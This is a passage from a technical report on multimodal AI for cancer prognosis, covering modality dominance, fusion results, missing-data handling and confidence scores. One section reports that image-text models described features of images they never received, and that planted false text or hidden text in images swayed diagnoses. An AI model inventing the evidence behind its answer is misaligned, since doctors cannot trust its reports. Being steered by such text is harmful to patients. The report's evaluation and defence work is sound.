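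Chance also affects which input a model learns to use. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves this for networks with two inputs. The weights start out random, so for each class one input happens to match them slightly better than the other. Training amplifies that small lead until the network's neurons respond only to that input. The favoured input can differ between classes, so a model could in principle recognise one tumour type from its slides and another from its genes. Retraining from different random weights could change which input it uses for each type.

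The input that dominates training is not always the more useful one, which makes the problem worse. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) reports that joint training on CREMA-D, a set of acted emotional speech clips, underused the video even though it was more informative than the sound. On a dataset about humour, the network made good use of the video even though it carried less information.

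None of these experiments used cancer data, but cancer models could have the same problem because their inputs differ greatly in size. One slide can supply thousands of tiles, while a clinical record may contain perhaps ten numbers. *PS3* (2025) describes a survival model that combines slides, gene data and pathology reports, and identifies this imbalance as a main obstacle because the modality with the most data can dominate. The model compresses the large inputs into a small number of summaries before combining the modalities.

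### Why the final accuracy looks fine

A fused model can outperform every single-input model and still have an undertrained encoder (the part that reads one input). *Detached and Interactive Multimodal Learning* (2024) describes it as common for the encoders in a fused model to do worse than encoders trained alone, even when the fused model performs better overall.

Suppose a model trained only on slides is right for 74% of patients, one trained only on gene data is right for 78%, and the fused model is right for 80%. The developer reports a gain of two points over the better single-input model. But the slide encoder inside the fused model might be right for only 60% of patients when tested alone. Almost all of the fused model's accuracy would then come from the gene data, and the developer couldn't tell from these figures whether a network that had learned both inputs properly would have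 reached 80% or 86%.

This weakness doesn't show up on the test set because the gene data there are as good as those used in training. Errors appear when a laboratory swaps two samples or changes its sequencing method. If the slide then looks aggressive but the gene data look harmless, a model that had learned to use both inputs might give a middling score, while one that relies on the gene data gives a confident low score, which is a silent failure as defined earlier.

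### Two simple tests

The easiest check is to train a separate model on each input and compare these models with the fused one. Bui and colleagues arrange such results in a grid that covers each input alone and each pair. They tested it on heart data that combined an ultrasound, an ECG and a simulated set of laboratory values. The average error was 9.7 percentage points with the ultrasound alone, 12.9 with the ECG and 13.4 with the laboratory values. Adding either of the weaker inputs to the ultrasound reduced the error to about 8.3, while the two weaker ones together gave 11.3. The grid shows that the ultrasound is hard to replace and that the other two inputs partly duplicate each other. The researchers had built this pattern into the data, so the result shows only that the grid can detect it.

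Single-input models measure how much information each input contains, but finding out how much of it the fused model uses requires a test on the fused model itself. The usual test is to shuffle one input between patients. For example, each patient keeps their own slide but gets another patient's gene data, and the model predicts again with its weights unchanged. If accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, the model was barely using the gene data. If it falls to 55%, the model relied heavily on the gene data.

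The two tests work best together. If gene data alone predict well but shuffling them doesn't affect the fused model, either the model has failed to learn from them or the slide already carries the same information. If gene data alone predict no better than guessing, the fused model should ignore them.

Accuracy can miss a model's use of an input, because a prediction can change a lot without becoming wrong. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) attributes inconsistent findings between studies to their reliance on accuracy. *SIGMA* (2026) instead reports how often predictions changed in a model that estimates the severity of depression from recorded interviews. The model's developers shuffled one input at a time among 56 test participants and calculated the share whose predicted total score changed, averaged over five training runs.

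*SIGMA* also gives a reason to distrust attention as evidence that a model combines its inputs. Its network had cross-attention layers, which, like co-attention, are meant to weight one input by another. In every training run, these layers weighted everything the participant had said equally, so they only computed an average. A cancer model with co-attention may likewise have learned nothing about how tissue and genes relate.

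Some developers blank out an input instead of shuffling it. This is quicker, but it gives the model something it may never have seen in training, so the drop in performance reflects both the lost information and the model's reaction to an unfamiliar input. Shuffling keeps each input realistic but can create combinations that no real patient would have. In a dataset with 32 cancers, a kidney slide could be paired with gene data from a brain tumour, so it makes sense to shuffle only among patients with the same cancer.

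*Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) shows that how much a model relies on an input can depend heavily on the task. Replacing measurements of brain structure with a "never measured" marker lowered AUROC by 0.099 when the model diagnosed patients, but by only 0.016 when it predicted who would get worse. Cognitive tests mattered most for the second task, with a drop of 0.062. In one test, AUROC rose slightly after the researchers disrupted the family history data. They caution against a medical interpretation of this rise because overlapping inputs or chance can produce it.

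Reports of "percentage contributions" need particular care because the percentages always add up to 100%, however little the model uses any of its inputs. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (2025), which covers a rare type of breast tumour, set the ultrasound image and the clinical data to zero in turn, recorded how far the predicted probability of malignancy moved, and scaled the two changes to add up to one. This gave 63% for the ultrasound and 37% for the clinical data. Changes of 0.63 and 0.37 in the probability would give the same percentages as changes of 0.0063 and 0.0037.

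Once a test has shown that one input dominates, developers can try several remedies. Wu and colleagues tracked how fast their network was learning from each input and steered training towards the underused one, which improved accuracy on all three of their datasets. Another method, modality dropout, hides an input at random during training so that the network has to learn from the others. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes free-text clinical notes as the most common dominant input in models of health records, and notes that it is still unclear whether the benefits of such remedies add up or overlap. Late fusion avoids competition between inputs if each input's model trains separately on its own loss.

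### Does fusion help in cancer?

The best evidence in favour comes from the TCGA study by Song and colleagues, which used that kind of late fusion. Slides, gene expression and pathology reports each gave a C-index of about 0.75 alone across all patients. Pairs of them gave between 0.774 and 0.780, all three together 0.788, and all three with demographic data 0.795. Adding cancer type gave 0.793, probably because the other inputs had already captured most of the useful information in it. Each new input brought a smaller gain than the one before, but the three main modalities clearly didn't all carry the same information.

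The gain also appears within most individual cancers. The table compares the best single input with the fusion of all inputs in the eight most common cancers.

| Cancer | Best single input | C-index | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Slides | 0.648 | 0.720 |
| Kidney (clear cell) | Reports | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| Endometrial | Reports | 0.723 | 0.758 |
| Thyroid | Demographics | 0.885 | 0.787 |
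| Lower-grade brain tumours | Gene expression | 0.790 | 0.840 |
| Head and neck | Slides | 0.636 | 0.650 |
| Lung (squamous) | Slides | 0.598 | 0.626 |
| Lung (adenocarcinoma) | Reports | 0.645 | 0.687 |

No single input is best for every cancer, which is a good argument for using several. Thyroid cancer is the exception to the gain from combining inputs, since age, sex, race and ethnicity alone did much better there than the full model. This is probably because the final Cox model gives each modality one weight for all 32 cancers, so it can't weight age more heavily in the cancer where age matters most. Some cancers also had very few deaths in each test fold, so the thyroid figures may be unreliable.

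Two things weaken the case a little. First, a Cox model given only cancer type and demographic data scored 0.747, about as well as any one of the foundation models' embeddings, so much of the 0.795 can be reached without a slide or a gene test. Second, although the team balanced its folds by age, sex, race, ethnicity, cancer type and deaths, it did not keep each hospital in a single fold. Some of the gain could therefore come from features that identify the hospital, and the team ran no outside test to rule that out.

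Papers that introduce a new fusion method usually report gains as well. *PS3* beat single-input models on six TCGA cohorts. In *Advancing Cancer Prognosis with Hierarchical Fusion* (2026), models that used protein measurements along with genes and slides did 1.1% to 5.4% better on five cancer datasets than models without protein measurements. These results are useful, but developers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the baselines.

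Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, and they had no new fusion method to promote. They compared slides, gene expression and three kinds of fusion on commercial data from 3,747 breast cancer and 3,887 lung cancer patients. Slides were better for identifying where a biopsy came from, and gene expression was generally better for molecular features. Fusion gave the highest AUROC for one breast cancer task, detecting whether stretches of DNA had lost one of their two copies. But in lung cancer, gene expression alone had the highest accuracy (0.697) for tumour mutation burden, a count of mutations that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. Co-attention and late fusion were both notably less accurate.

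Hu and colleagues conclude that fusion can do harm when one modality carries most of the signal. That is plausible, but this example doesn't establish it. With 300 test patients, an accuracy near 0.70 is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, and the team used a single random seed. The genes also may not have carried much more signal than the slides. The gene model was right for 209 patients and the slide model in the main comparison for 193, but a slide model built on a different foundation model was right for 205.

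*Synergy vs. Noise* (2025) tested the effect of a weak input more directly. It used clinical data, slides and MRI scans from 95 prostate cancer patients to predict how soon the cancer would return after surgery. The C-index was 0.804 with clinical data alone, 0.794 with slides alone and 0.558 with MRI alone, which is close to guessing. Combining clinical data with slides raised it to 0.835. Adding MRI lowered the C-index in every case, from 0.804 to 0.759 for clinical data, from 0.794 to 0.750 for slides, and from 0.835 to 0.800 for the two together.

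A useless input should do no harm if the network learns to ignore it, but learning this takes enough data. Each training set had about 76 patients, few enough that some MRI features would match their outcomes by chance, and the network can't distinguish those matches from real biological relationships. The test sets were even smaller, with 19 patients and about five recurrences each, and scores varied by about 0.10 between them. The drop of 0.035 is well within that range. It is more believable because it appeared in all three combinations and with both fusion methods, although always in the same 95 patients. MRI may still be useful in prostate cancer, since the researchers used only one of the three available types of MRI image and a general-purpose network to analyze it.

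Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-driven fusion of pathology and spatial transcriptomics for interpretable survival prediction*, found that whether combining inputs helps or hurts can depend on the outcome being predicted. They studied 92 patients with triple-negative breast cancer, using slides and measurements of gene activity at many spots on the same tissue. With one standard method, slides alone scored 0.604 for relapse-free survival and gene activity alone scored 0.601, but averaging the two gave 0.540. For a closely related outcome, survival free of invasive breast cancer, averaging gave 0.568, better than either slides (0.550) or gene activity (0.476) alone. The team's own model, PathoSpatial, was best on four of five outcomes. On the fifth, overall survival, a simpler model that averaged its inputs did better. With so few patients, much of this variation is probably noise.

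Whether fusion seems to help can also depend on the baseline. *A Multimodal Dataset for Survival Prediction in Resected Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (Nguyen, Tettey and colleagues, 2026) reports on 302 patients who had surgery for pancreatic cancer, 253 of whom died during follow-up. A neural network that used only slides scored 0.603, and adding clinical data raised this to 0.619. A plain Cox model scored higher, at 0.649, using only seven clinical variables, including age, tumour grade and the share of lymph nodes with cancer. The fused model did beat every other neural network in the comparison, including one that used the same clinical variables without slides. It may therefore have trailed the Cox model because neural networks were poorly suited to training sets of only 152 patients, and not because of the slides.

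These studies suggest that fusion helps when each input predicts reasonably well alone and there are thousands of patients to learn from. A hundred patients are too few to say much about whether it helps. Most of these comparisons also trained and tested on patients from the same source, and Kim and Hwang's lung cancer study showed that a gain from adding CT scans to slides can become a loss at a hospital not included in training.

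### General models that read images and text

Doctors can also give a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 a scan or slide and describe the patient in words. These models aren't trained for a single cancer task, and their developers don't publish the training data, so a hospital can't retrain them on one input at a time. It can still remove or swap an input and check whether the output changes.

Models that take images and text tend to rely more on the text than on the images. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) describes this as a consistent finding and shows that merely mentioning a brain scan in the prompt can shift a clinical model's prediction.

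In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested models on 945 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question has a medical image, five possible answers and text ranging from just "What is the diagnosis?" to a detailed history. GPT-4V Turbo, the best model in the study, was right 63% of the time with image and text, 48% with text alone and 37% with the image alone. The journal's readers averaged 49%, and guessing would give 20%.

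The model used the images, since it was 15 points better with them than without. But its advantage over human readers came from the text. It did worse than the readers when the question contained almost no information, and its accuracy rose as the text got longer, while theirs did not. With the most informative texts, it did equally well without the image. On 69 long case reports from the same journal, adding images either made no difference or made the answers worse.

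In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a wider set of stress tests on six newer models. They removed the images from 743 NEJM questions, then repeated the test on 175 questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for every model except DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly throughout.

| Model | 743 questions, with image | Image removed | 175 image-dependent questions, with image | Image removed |
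|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

On a second set of questions, from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% when the images were removed. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

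The last column shows that four models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing on questions that should have been unanswerable. The answer options partly explain this. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the same as guessing. It had apparently been using the combination of options as a clue. With the image, the same change made the questions easier, and accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%.

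GPT-4o has the worst score in that column but arguably the best behaviour. It mostly refused to answer, which this report calls a loud failure because the doctor can see that something is missing. The other models failed silently by picking an option, and some, when asked to explain their answer, described features of an image they had never received.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The team reads this as a sign that the models had learned to associate certain images with certain answers and don't really combine image and text. That seems too harsh, because a model that ignored the image would have kept its original answers. Since 83.3% of GPT-5's original answers had been right, and would now be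 wrong, it could have scored at most 16.7% after the swap. It scored about three times that, so it must have followed the new image in many cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of the replacement images may also have been harder to read.

Both studies use questions from across medicine and don't report separate scores for cancer. Journals also pick unusual cases, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from the work of a tumour board. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. The tests are easy to repeat on any new model, and they matter for cancer because a pathology report often names the tumour. A model that gets the report along with the slide can give the right diagnosis without using the slide, and will repeat any mistake in the report.

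### Misleading text and deliberate manipulation

Buckley and colleagues also tested what happens when the text is wrong. They took the 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a wrong suggestion from a made-up colleague. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. When they instead added an invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

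The 100% baseline is slightly too high, because the team selected questions the model had answered correctly, and its answers sometimes changed between attempts. It would have got a few wrong on a second try even without the colleague's suggestion. But random variation would have spread the wrong answers over all the options. After the suggestion, the model chose the suggested disease in 68% of cases and another wrong answer in only 5.2%.

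A mistake in a referral letter could have the same effect as a deliberate lie. Someone who wants to manipulate a diagnosis may only need to change a sentence in the patient's record, without altering the scan. In this experiment the false text was in plain view, so a careful doctor could have noticed it. Small or faint text inside the image is harder to spot, and models that can read words in pictures may treat it as part of the question.

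An attacker could also alter the image's pixels. A network's score depends on very many pixels, so changes too small to see can add up if they push the score in the same direction. Developers can train a network on images altered in this way, which makes it more resistant to similar changes but not necessarily to new kinds. If the model relies on both modalities, the second also offers some protection, because the attacker has to make the two inputs agree.

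A hospital could guard against misleading text by running the model with and without the text and having a doctor review every case where the answers differ. This would have caught most of the errors that Buckley and colleagues provoked, because the model had got all those images right without the text. It would also raise many false alarms. GPT-4V Turbo was right on 63% of all the questions with both inputs but only 37% with the image alone, so the two answers must have differed on at least 26% of questions that nobody had tampered with.

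## What happens when one kind of data is missing?

Hospitals often have to run a multimodal model without one of its inputs because nobody collected it. *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* (2025) notes that laboratories routinely archive slides for most cancer patients, but matching RNA sequencing, which measures gene expression, is often unavailable.

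### Why data go missing

Cost is the most obvious reason a kind of data is missing. RNA sequencing costs $1,000 to $3,000 per patient, according to *A cancer-type-aware framework for robust multimodal survival prediction under missing modalities* by Song, Zhan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Song and colleagues cited above for late fusion. *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities* by Xing, Mo and colleagues (2026) adds that the tissue sample may run out and that some centres have little equipment for digitising slides. Two hospitals may also run gene tests that measure different genes. In the squamous lung cancer data that Yavuz and colleagues used, TCGA covered 197 genes and the outside cohort only 22 of them.

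These gaps are rarely random. A small biopsy runs out sooner than a large one, poorer hospitals order fewer expensive tests, and a doctor may request a gene test only when the result could change the treatment. Patients who miss a test therefore tend to differ from those who get it.

The difference can be large, as in the TCGA records on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Yavuz and colleagues used 532 of these patients, of whom 276 had both a slide and gene data. About 86% of those 276 died during follow-up, and the published figures imply that only 73% of the other 256 did. This gap may only reflect hospitals following some patients for longer than others. Either way, a model could learn that a missing input predicts longer survival, which would be another shortcut like the site signature.

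Missing data could also make care less equal. In VJOncology's *Challenges in integrating multimodal cancer AI models in clinical practice*, a video from a 2025 conference, Jana Lipkova of the University of California, Irvine, is concerned that multimodal fusion may worsen disparities between patients. This could happen if patients at hospitals without the expensive tests get less accurate predictions.

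### How a filled-in value hides the gap

Most neural networks expect a fixed number of inputs, so the software has to fill in any missing values. A common choice is the average across the training patients. Developers usually rescale their data so that this average is zero, in which case the missing values are filled with zeros.

Suppose a model calculates risk as 0.5 × slide score + 1.0 × gene score and classifies patients above 1.0 as high risk. A patient with a slide score of 0.6 and a gene score of 1.8 has a risk of 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1, so she is classified as high risk. If her gene score is missing and the software sets it to 0, her risk becomes 0.3, the same as for a patient with the same slide score whose gene score really is 0. The model now classifies her as low risk, and a monitor that looks for borderline scores would not flag her because 0.3 is too far below the threshold.

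Filling also changes how many patients the model identifies as high risk. Suppose the two scores are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With complete data, about 19% of patients have a risk above 1.0. Without gene scores, only patients with a slide score above 2.0 exceed that threshold, which is about 2% of them. A hospital that never orders the gene test would find almost nobody at high risk, and its doctors might conclude that their patients were doing unusually well.

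Real models can do even worse, because a fused network that has learned to depend on gene data may make poor use of the slide. *Interpretable Multimodal Cancer Prototyping with Whole Slide Images and Incompletely Paired Genomics* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on TCGA patients with glioma, a group of brain tumours that includes glioblastoma. The table gives the C-index for survival when none, half or all of the patients lacked gene data.

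| Remedy | None missing | Half missing | All missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with the average | 0.792 | 0.702 | 0.584 |
| Reconstruct genes from the slide (autoencoder) | 0.792 | 0.722 | 0.612 |
| Separate model for each input | 0.790 | 0.754 | 0.694 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own generator | 0.832 | 0.778 | 0.760 |

When no patient has gene data, filling in the missing values gives every patient the same ones, so any difference between patients' predictions comes from the slides. Yet the fused model scored only 0.584 with filled-in gene values, while a slide-only model scored 0.706 on the same task. A hospital without gene data would do better to use the slide-only model.

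These figures measure ranking and do not count silent failures. *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper by Hou, Moraros and colleagues, cites what would be direct evidence of such failures. It reports that Lipkova and colleagues found standard survival models confidently assigning patients to the wrong risk group when an input was missing without notice. But the work it cites, *Artificial intelligence for multimodal data integration in oncology* (2022), is a review of methods, and its abstract mentions no such experiment. The claim is plausible, as the worked example shows, but it should count as unconfirmed until someone finds the experiment.

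### Generating the missing input

A second network can estimate each patient's missing gene data from the slide, instead of filling in the average. In Zhang and colleagues' generator, one network translates the slide's embedding into a gene embedding and another translates it back. Training penalises both networks if the result differs from the original embedding. A further network is trained to distinguish generated embeddings from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic values.

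The generated embedding is computed from the slide alone, so it can't add any information about the patient that the slide lacks. The model using it still performed better than the best slide-only model in the comparison (0.760 against 0.737), probably because training with real gene data taught the network which tissue features to use.

The benefit mostly disappeared in outside patients. In 177 people with glioblastoma from another collection, the C-index was 0.640 with real gene data and 0.529 with generated data, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The TCGA test was easier because it mixed glioblastoma with slower-growing gliomas, and telling those apart already predicts survival fairly well. But this difference in difficulty can't explain the gap between real and generated gene data in the same outside patients.

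Kim and Hwang (2026), in *MUST*, try to generate as little as possible. (They also developed CRUX, the lung cancer model described earlier.) MUST splits each input's embedding into a part that it shares with the other input and a part specific to itself:

g_P = u_P + c and g_G = u_G + c

Here g_P and g_G are the embeddings of the slide and the genes, c is the shared part, and u_P and u_G are the specific parts. If the gene data are missing, the model finds c by subtracting u_P from g_P. It then has to generate only u_G, using a diffusion model that is guided by c and turns random noise into a realistic value in small steps.

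On five TCGA cancers, MUST had an average C-index of 0.742 with complete data, 0.716 without genomics and 0.739 without slides. The best competing method scored 0.697 without genomics. In three of the five cancers, MUST did very slightly better with a generated slide component than with the real one. Kim and Hwang suggest that generation smooths out noise in the slide features. Alternatively, the model may have made little use of information that only the slides could provide, which would be a case of modality dominance.

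The specific part u_G is meant to contain only what cannot be inferred from the slide, so the diffusion model can supply a value typical of similar patients but not the patient's own. MUST generates five such values and averages them before making its prediction, which discards all information about how much they differ.

Suppose a generator proposed gene scores of −1.1, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.4 for the patient in the worked example. Their average is 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.4 and puts her in the low-risk group. Used separately, the five scores give risks from −0.8 to 1.7, one of which is above the threshold. Showing a doctor that spread would take very little extra computing, because the five scores already exist.

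Diffusion may not be the best generator, either. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their own generator with a diffusion model, accuracy at grading gliomas without gene data fell from 72% to 50%.

### Training with gaps and marking them

Modality dropout, described earlier as a remedy for dominance, also trains a network to work without an input. Developers often combine it with a presence mask, a list of ones and zeros that records which inputs a patient has. The mask lets the network distinguish an average gene score from an unknown one.

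The cancer-type-aware framework uses both. It requires a slide for every patient and accepts RNA data and pathology reports when they exist. Its fusion step gives each input a weight, and the weights add up to one. If an input is missing, the software subtracts a billion from that input's score before converting the scores into weights, so the missing input gets a weight of practically zero.

Suppose the weights are 0.25 for the slide, 0.60 for RNA and 0.15 for the report. If RNA is masked and the other scores stay the same, the slide's weight rises to 0.625 and the report's to 0.375. The mask stops the filled-in zero from pulling the result towards the average. But the weights still add up to one, and nothing in the prediction shows that RNA was missing.

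Song and colleagues tested the framework on ten TCGA cancers by removing inputs at random. With RNA missing for 20%, 50% and 80% of patients, the mean C-index was 0.621, 0.618 and 0.627. With reports missing instead, it fell from 0.606 to 0.588 and then 0.568. The team regards the steady RNA scores as a sign of robustness. Those scores could also mean that the model hardly used RNA, since removing a useful input from four times as many patients should lower the score. The results with complete data don't settle which explanation is right. Compared with the full model's 0.670, performance dropped sharply at 20% missing and no further, but compared with the 0.625 of a version trained separately on each cancer, it barely dropped.

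Even with a mask, the values the software substitutes for missing data affect the model's performance. In a colorectal cancer cohort of 1,679 patients at four centres, Hou and colleagues report a C-index of 0.812 with a learned placeholder and 0.711 with zeros. The placeholder is a list of numbers that training adjusts to work best for patients without that input. Removing the presence flags lowered the C-index to 0.768.

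Yavuz and colleagues tested masks on patients from outside TCGA. Their model, MIST, leaves missing inputs out of its calculations. During training, it drops the slide 30% of the time and hides up to half of each patient's gene features. They also built three standard fusion designs with and without masks, including bilinear fusion, which multiplies the features of the two inputs together.

| Model | Colon | Glioblastoma | Kidney | Lung (squamous) |
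|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 0.581 | 0.473 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
| Joined, with mask | 0.558 | 0.473 | 0.575 | 0.522 |
| Bilinear | 0.538 | 0.483 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Bilinear, with mask | 0.479 | 0.568 | 0.602 | 0.533 |
| Co-attention | 0.541 | 0.483 | 0.562 | 0.524 |
| Co-attention, with mask | 0.612 | 0.492 | 0.571 | 0.497 |
| MIST | 0.669 | 0.584 | 0.646 | 0.571 |

Masks raised the C-index in seven of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in four. The largest gain was for bilinear fusion in glioblastoma, the only cancer in which some training patients lacked a whole input. When the team retrained on the 276 patients with complete data, the mask no longer helped (C-index 0.533 without it, 0.514 with it). So masks may help mainly when inputs are actually missing from the training data, although many of these differences in C-index are no larger than the variation between training runs.

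Every outside patient had both a slide and gene data, so the table doesn't show how MIST performs when a hospital lacks one of them. The lung cohort comes closest, because 175 of the 197 genes were missing for everyone. MIST was the best model there, but hiding genes during training had not helped, since it scored 0.571 with that step and 0.577 without it. Perhaps this is because training hid a random set of at most half the genes, while the lung cohort lacked the same 89% for every patient.

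*A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities* (2026) also reports mixed results from modality dropout. More dropout helped its model in lung adenocarcinoma but made little difference in squamous lung cancer.

A developer can avoid masks by training a separate model for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have seven combinations and five have 31, so some of the models would have very few patients to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version, a form of late fusion that combines whichever predictions are available. It performed much better than filling when inputs were missing. The hospital also knows which models produced each prediction and can look up how accurate they are for patients with the same inputs, a practical advantage that the C-index doesn't measure.

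### Evidence that shrinks when an input is missing

Xing and colleagues designed EMMS, published in June 2026, to show in its output that an input is missing. Each input produces a predicted survival time on a logarithmic scale (μ), a variance for the differences between similar patients, and a strength of evidence (h). The evidence is strong when the patient's data resemble patterns that the model learned in training. A missing input has h = 0, which means that it says nothing either way. The model then combines the slide (P) and the genes (G):

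μ = [d(h_P)μ_P + d(h_G)μ_G] / [d(h_P) + d(h_G)]

h = d(h_P) + d(h_G)

The function d(h) = ρ log(1 + h), with ρ between 0 and 1, keeps one very strong input from overwhelming the other.

Suppose the model predicts 55 months of survival from the slide, with a discounted evidence d(h_P) of 0.7, and 20 months from the genes, with a discounted evidence of 1.0. The combined prediction is about 30 months, with a total evidence of 1.7. If the gene data are missing, the prediction rises to 55 months, which is much too optimistic compared with the combined one. But at least the evidence shown next to it falls by more than half, to 0.7.

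Xing and colleagues tested EMMS on four TCGA cancers, keeping each hospital's patients together and removing 60% of the inputs at random. EMMS had a higher C-index than four competing methods on every cancer, whether the test patients had slides, gene data or both. It also had the lowest integrated Brier score each time. This score averages the squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and what happened, so it penalises badly calibrated probabilities as well as poor ranking. EMMS's calibration curves were closer to ideal than the other methods' curves.

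None of this shows that the evidence score can identify wrong predictions. The Brier score and the calibration curves assess survival probabilities across many patients, and the team did not test whether the model was wrong more often for patients with weak evidence. The formula lowers the evidence for every patient without gene data, including those whose predictions are correct, so the drop alone gives no more information than a label reading "no gene data".

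EMMS's own results show why the test is needed. Its C-index was higher with slides alone than with slides and gene data together in both kidney cancer (0.793 vs. 0.753) and stomach cancer (0.611 vs. 0.576). Removing the gene data always lowers the total evidence, yet in these two cancers the model ranked patients better without them. The differences are well within the variation between test folds, but they give no reason to assume that less evidence means more errors. This could be checked directly by sorting only the patients who lack gene data by evidence and seeing whether errors are more common among those with the least evidence.

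### Keeping the score up or telling the user

Most of this research tries to keep the C-index high when an input is missing. That is useful, but a doctor also needs to know when a prediction rests on less information. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, argues that the two goals can't be separated, because a model that loses an input and keeps the same confidence is miscalibrated by definition. The earlier studies of missing inputs that Moayedikia reviews did not measure this. The argument is general, and the paper's experiments are not on cancer.

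The argument that a model's confidence should fall when an input is missing seems right, unless that input carried no useful information. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time with complete data, but only 65% of the time without gene data. If it still reports 80% when gene data is missing, its C-index may look acceptable while doctors trust it too much.

A simple remedy is to lower the stated confidence by an amount that depends on which input is missing. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) does this for Alzheimer's disease. It measures how much predictions depend on each input and averages the result over all patients. This average can't show how much a missing input matters for a particular patient, because in cancer the slide alone is enough for some patients,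 while for others the prediction depends on genetic data.

A more individual warning could give each patient's chance of being high risk. In the worked example, the patient with a slide score of 0.6 needs a gene score above 0.7 to be high risk. If gene scores are spread as assumed earlier, the chance of that is 24%. The chance of being high risk is 7% for a patient with a slide score of −1.0 and 42% for one with a slide score of 1.6. Replacing the missing gene score with zero puts all three in the low-risk group. The percentages would help a doctor decide which of them should have a test that costs $1,000 or more.

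Hou and colleagues propose a system that responds to uncertainty automatically. It estimates the missing features many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the estimates vary. If they vary more than in 95% of complete cases, the system passes the case to a slower diffusion model that generates the missing data in more detail. The team has not yet evaluated this step. A detailed reconstruction may also look convincing enough to remove doubt, even though it adds no new measurement. Ordering the real test, or telling the doctor that it is missing, would be safer.

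Developers are under little pressure to report any of this. Yost and colleagues find that no current framework for reporting and evaluating medical AI specifies how a multimodal cancer tool should handle missing inputs. They want a cancer-specific extension that would require developers to report how well a model performs when one or more inputs are missing.

The percentage can still be wrong if the untested patients differ from the patients in the training data. The 24% is correct only if their gene scores average 0, as in the training data. If doctors at one hospital tend to skip the test for patients who are already very ill, the untested patients there might average 0.8, and the chance that this patient is high risk would be 54%. The tests of MUST, the cancer-type-aware framework and EMMS can't reveal this error, because the researchers removed the data themselves, without regard to how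 ill the patients were. To detect it, a hospital would have to run the gene test on some of the patients who would normally go without it.

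## Can a model's own confidence reveal its errors?

A classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, which gives a rough measure of its uncertainty. A hospital can turn these probabilities into a confidence score, accept the model's prediction when the score is high, and send the other cases to a pathologist. This is called selective prediction, and it catches errors only if wrong predictions tend to get lower scores than right ones.

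### How to compute a confidence score

The simplest confidence score is the highest class probability. If a model gives a lung tumour probabilities of 0.85 for adenocarcinoma and 0.15 for squamous cell carcinoma, its confidence is 0.85.

Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of one and highest when all classes are equally likely. For the lung tumour it is 0.42, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

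Top probability and entropy always rank patients' predictions in the same order of confidence when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose a model assigns three tumour grades probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one patient, and 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 for another. The second patient has the higher top probability, which indicates more confidence, but also the higher entropy (1.00 against 0.74), which indicates less. The entropy is higher because the probability is spread across all three grades, whereas almost all of the first patient's is split between two.

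A third kind of score measures how much the prediction varies when something irrelevant changes. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and runs the same image many times. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights. Test-time augmentation makes small changes to the image, such as rotating it. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, compared all three, including under a change of medical centre. The score is often the standard deviation of the predictions:

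σ = √[Σⱼ (yⱼ − μ)² / J]

where yⱼ is the prediction in run j, μ is the average and J is the number of runs. A small spread doesn't always mean a clear answer. If all 30 runs give 0.51, the spread is zero, but the model is close to tossing a coin.

### Ambiguous tissue and missing knowledge

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The tissue may be ambiguous, so that even an expert could not decide from the slide (aleatoric or data uncertainty). Or the training data may have included too few similar cases (epistemic or model uncertainty), which more data could fix.

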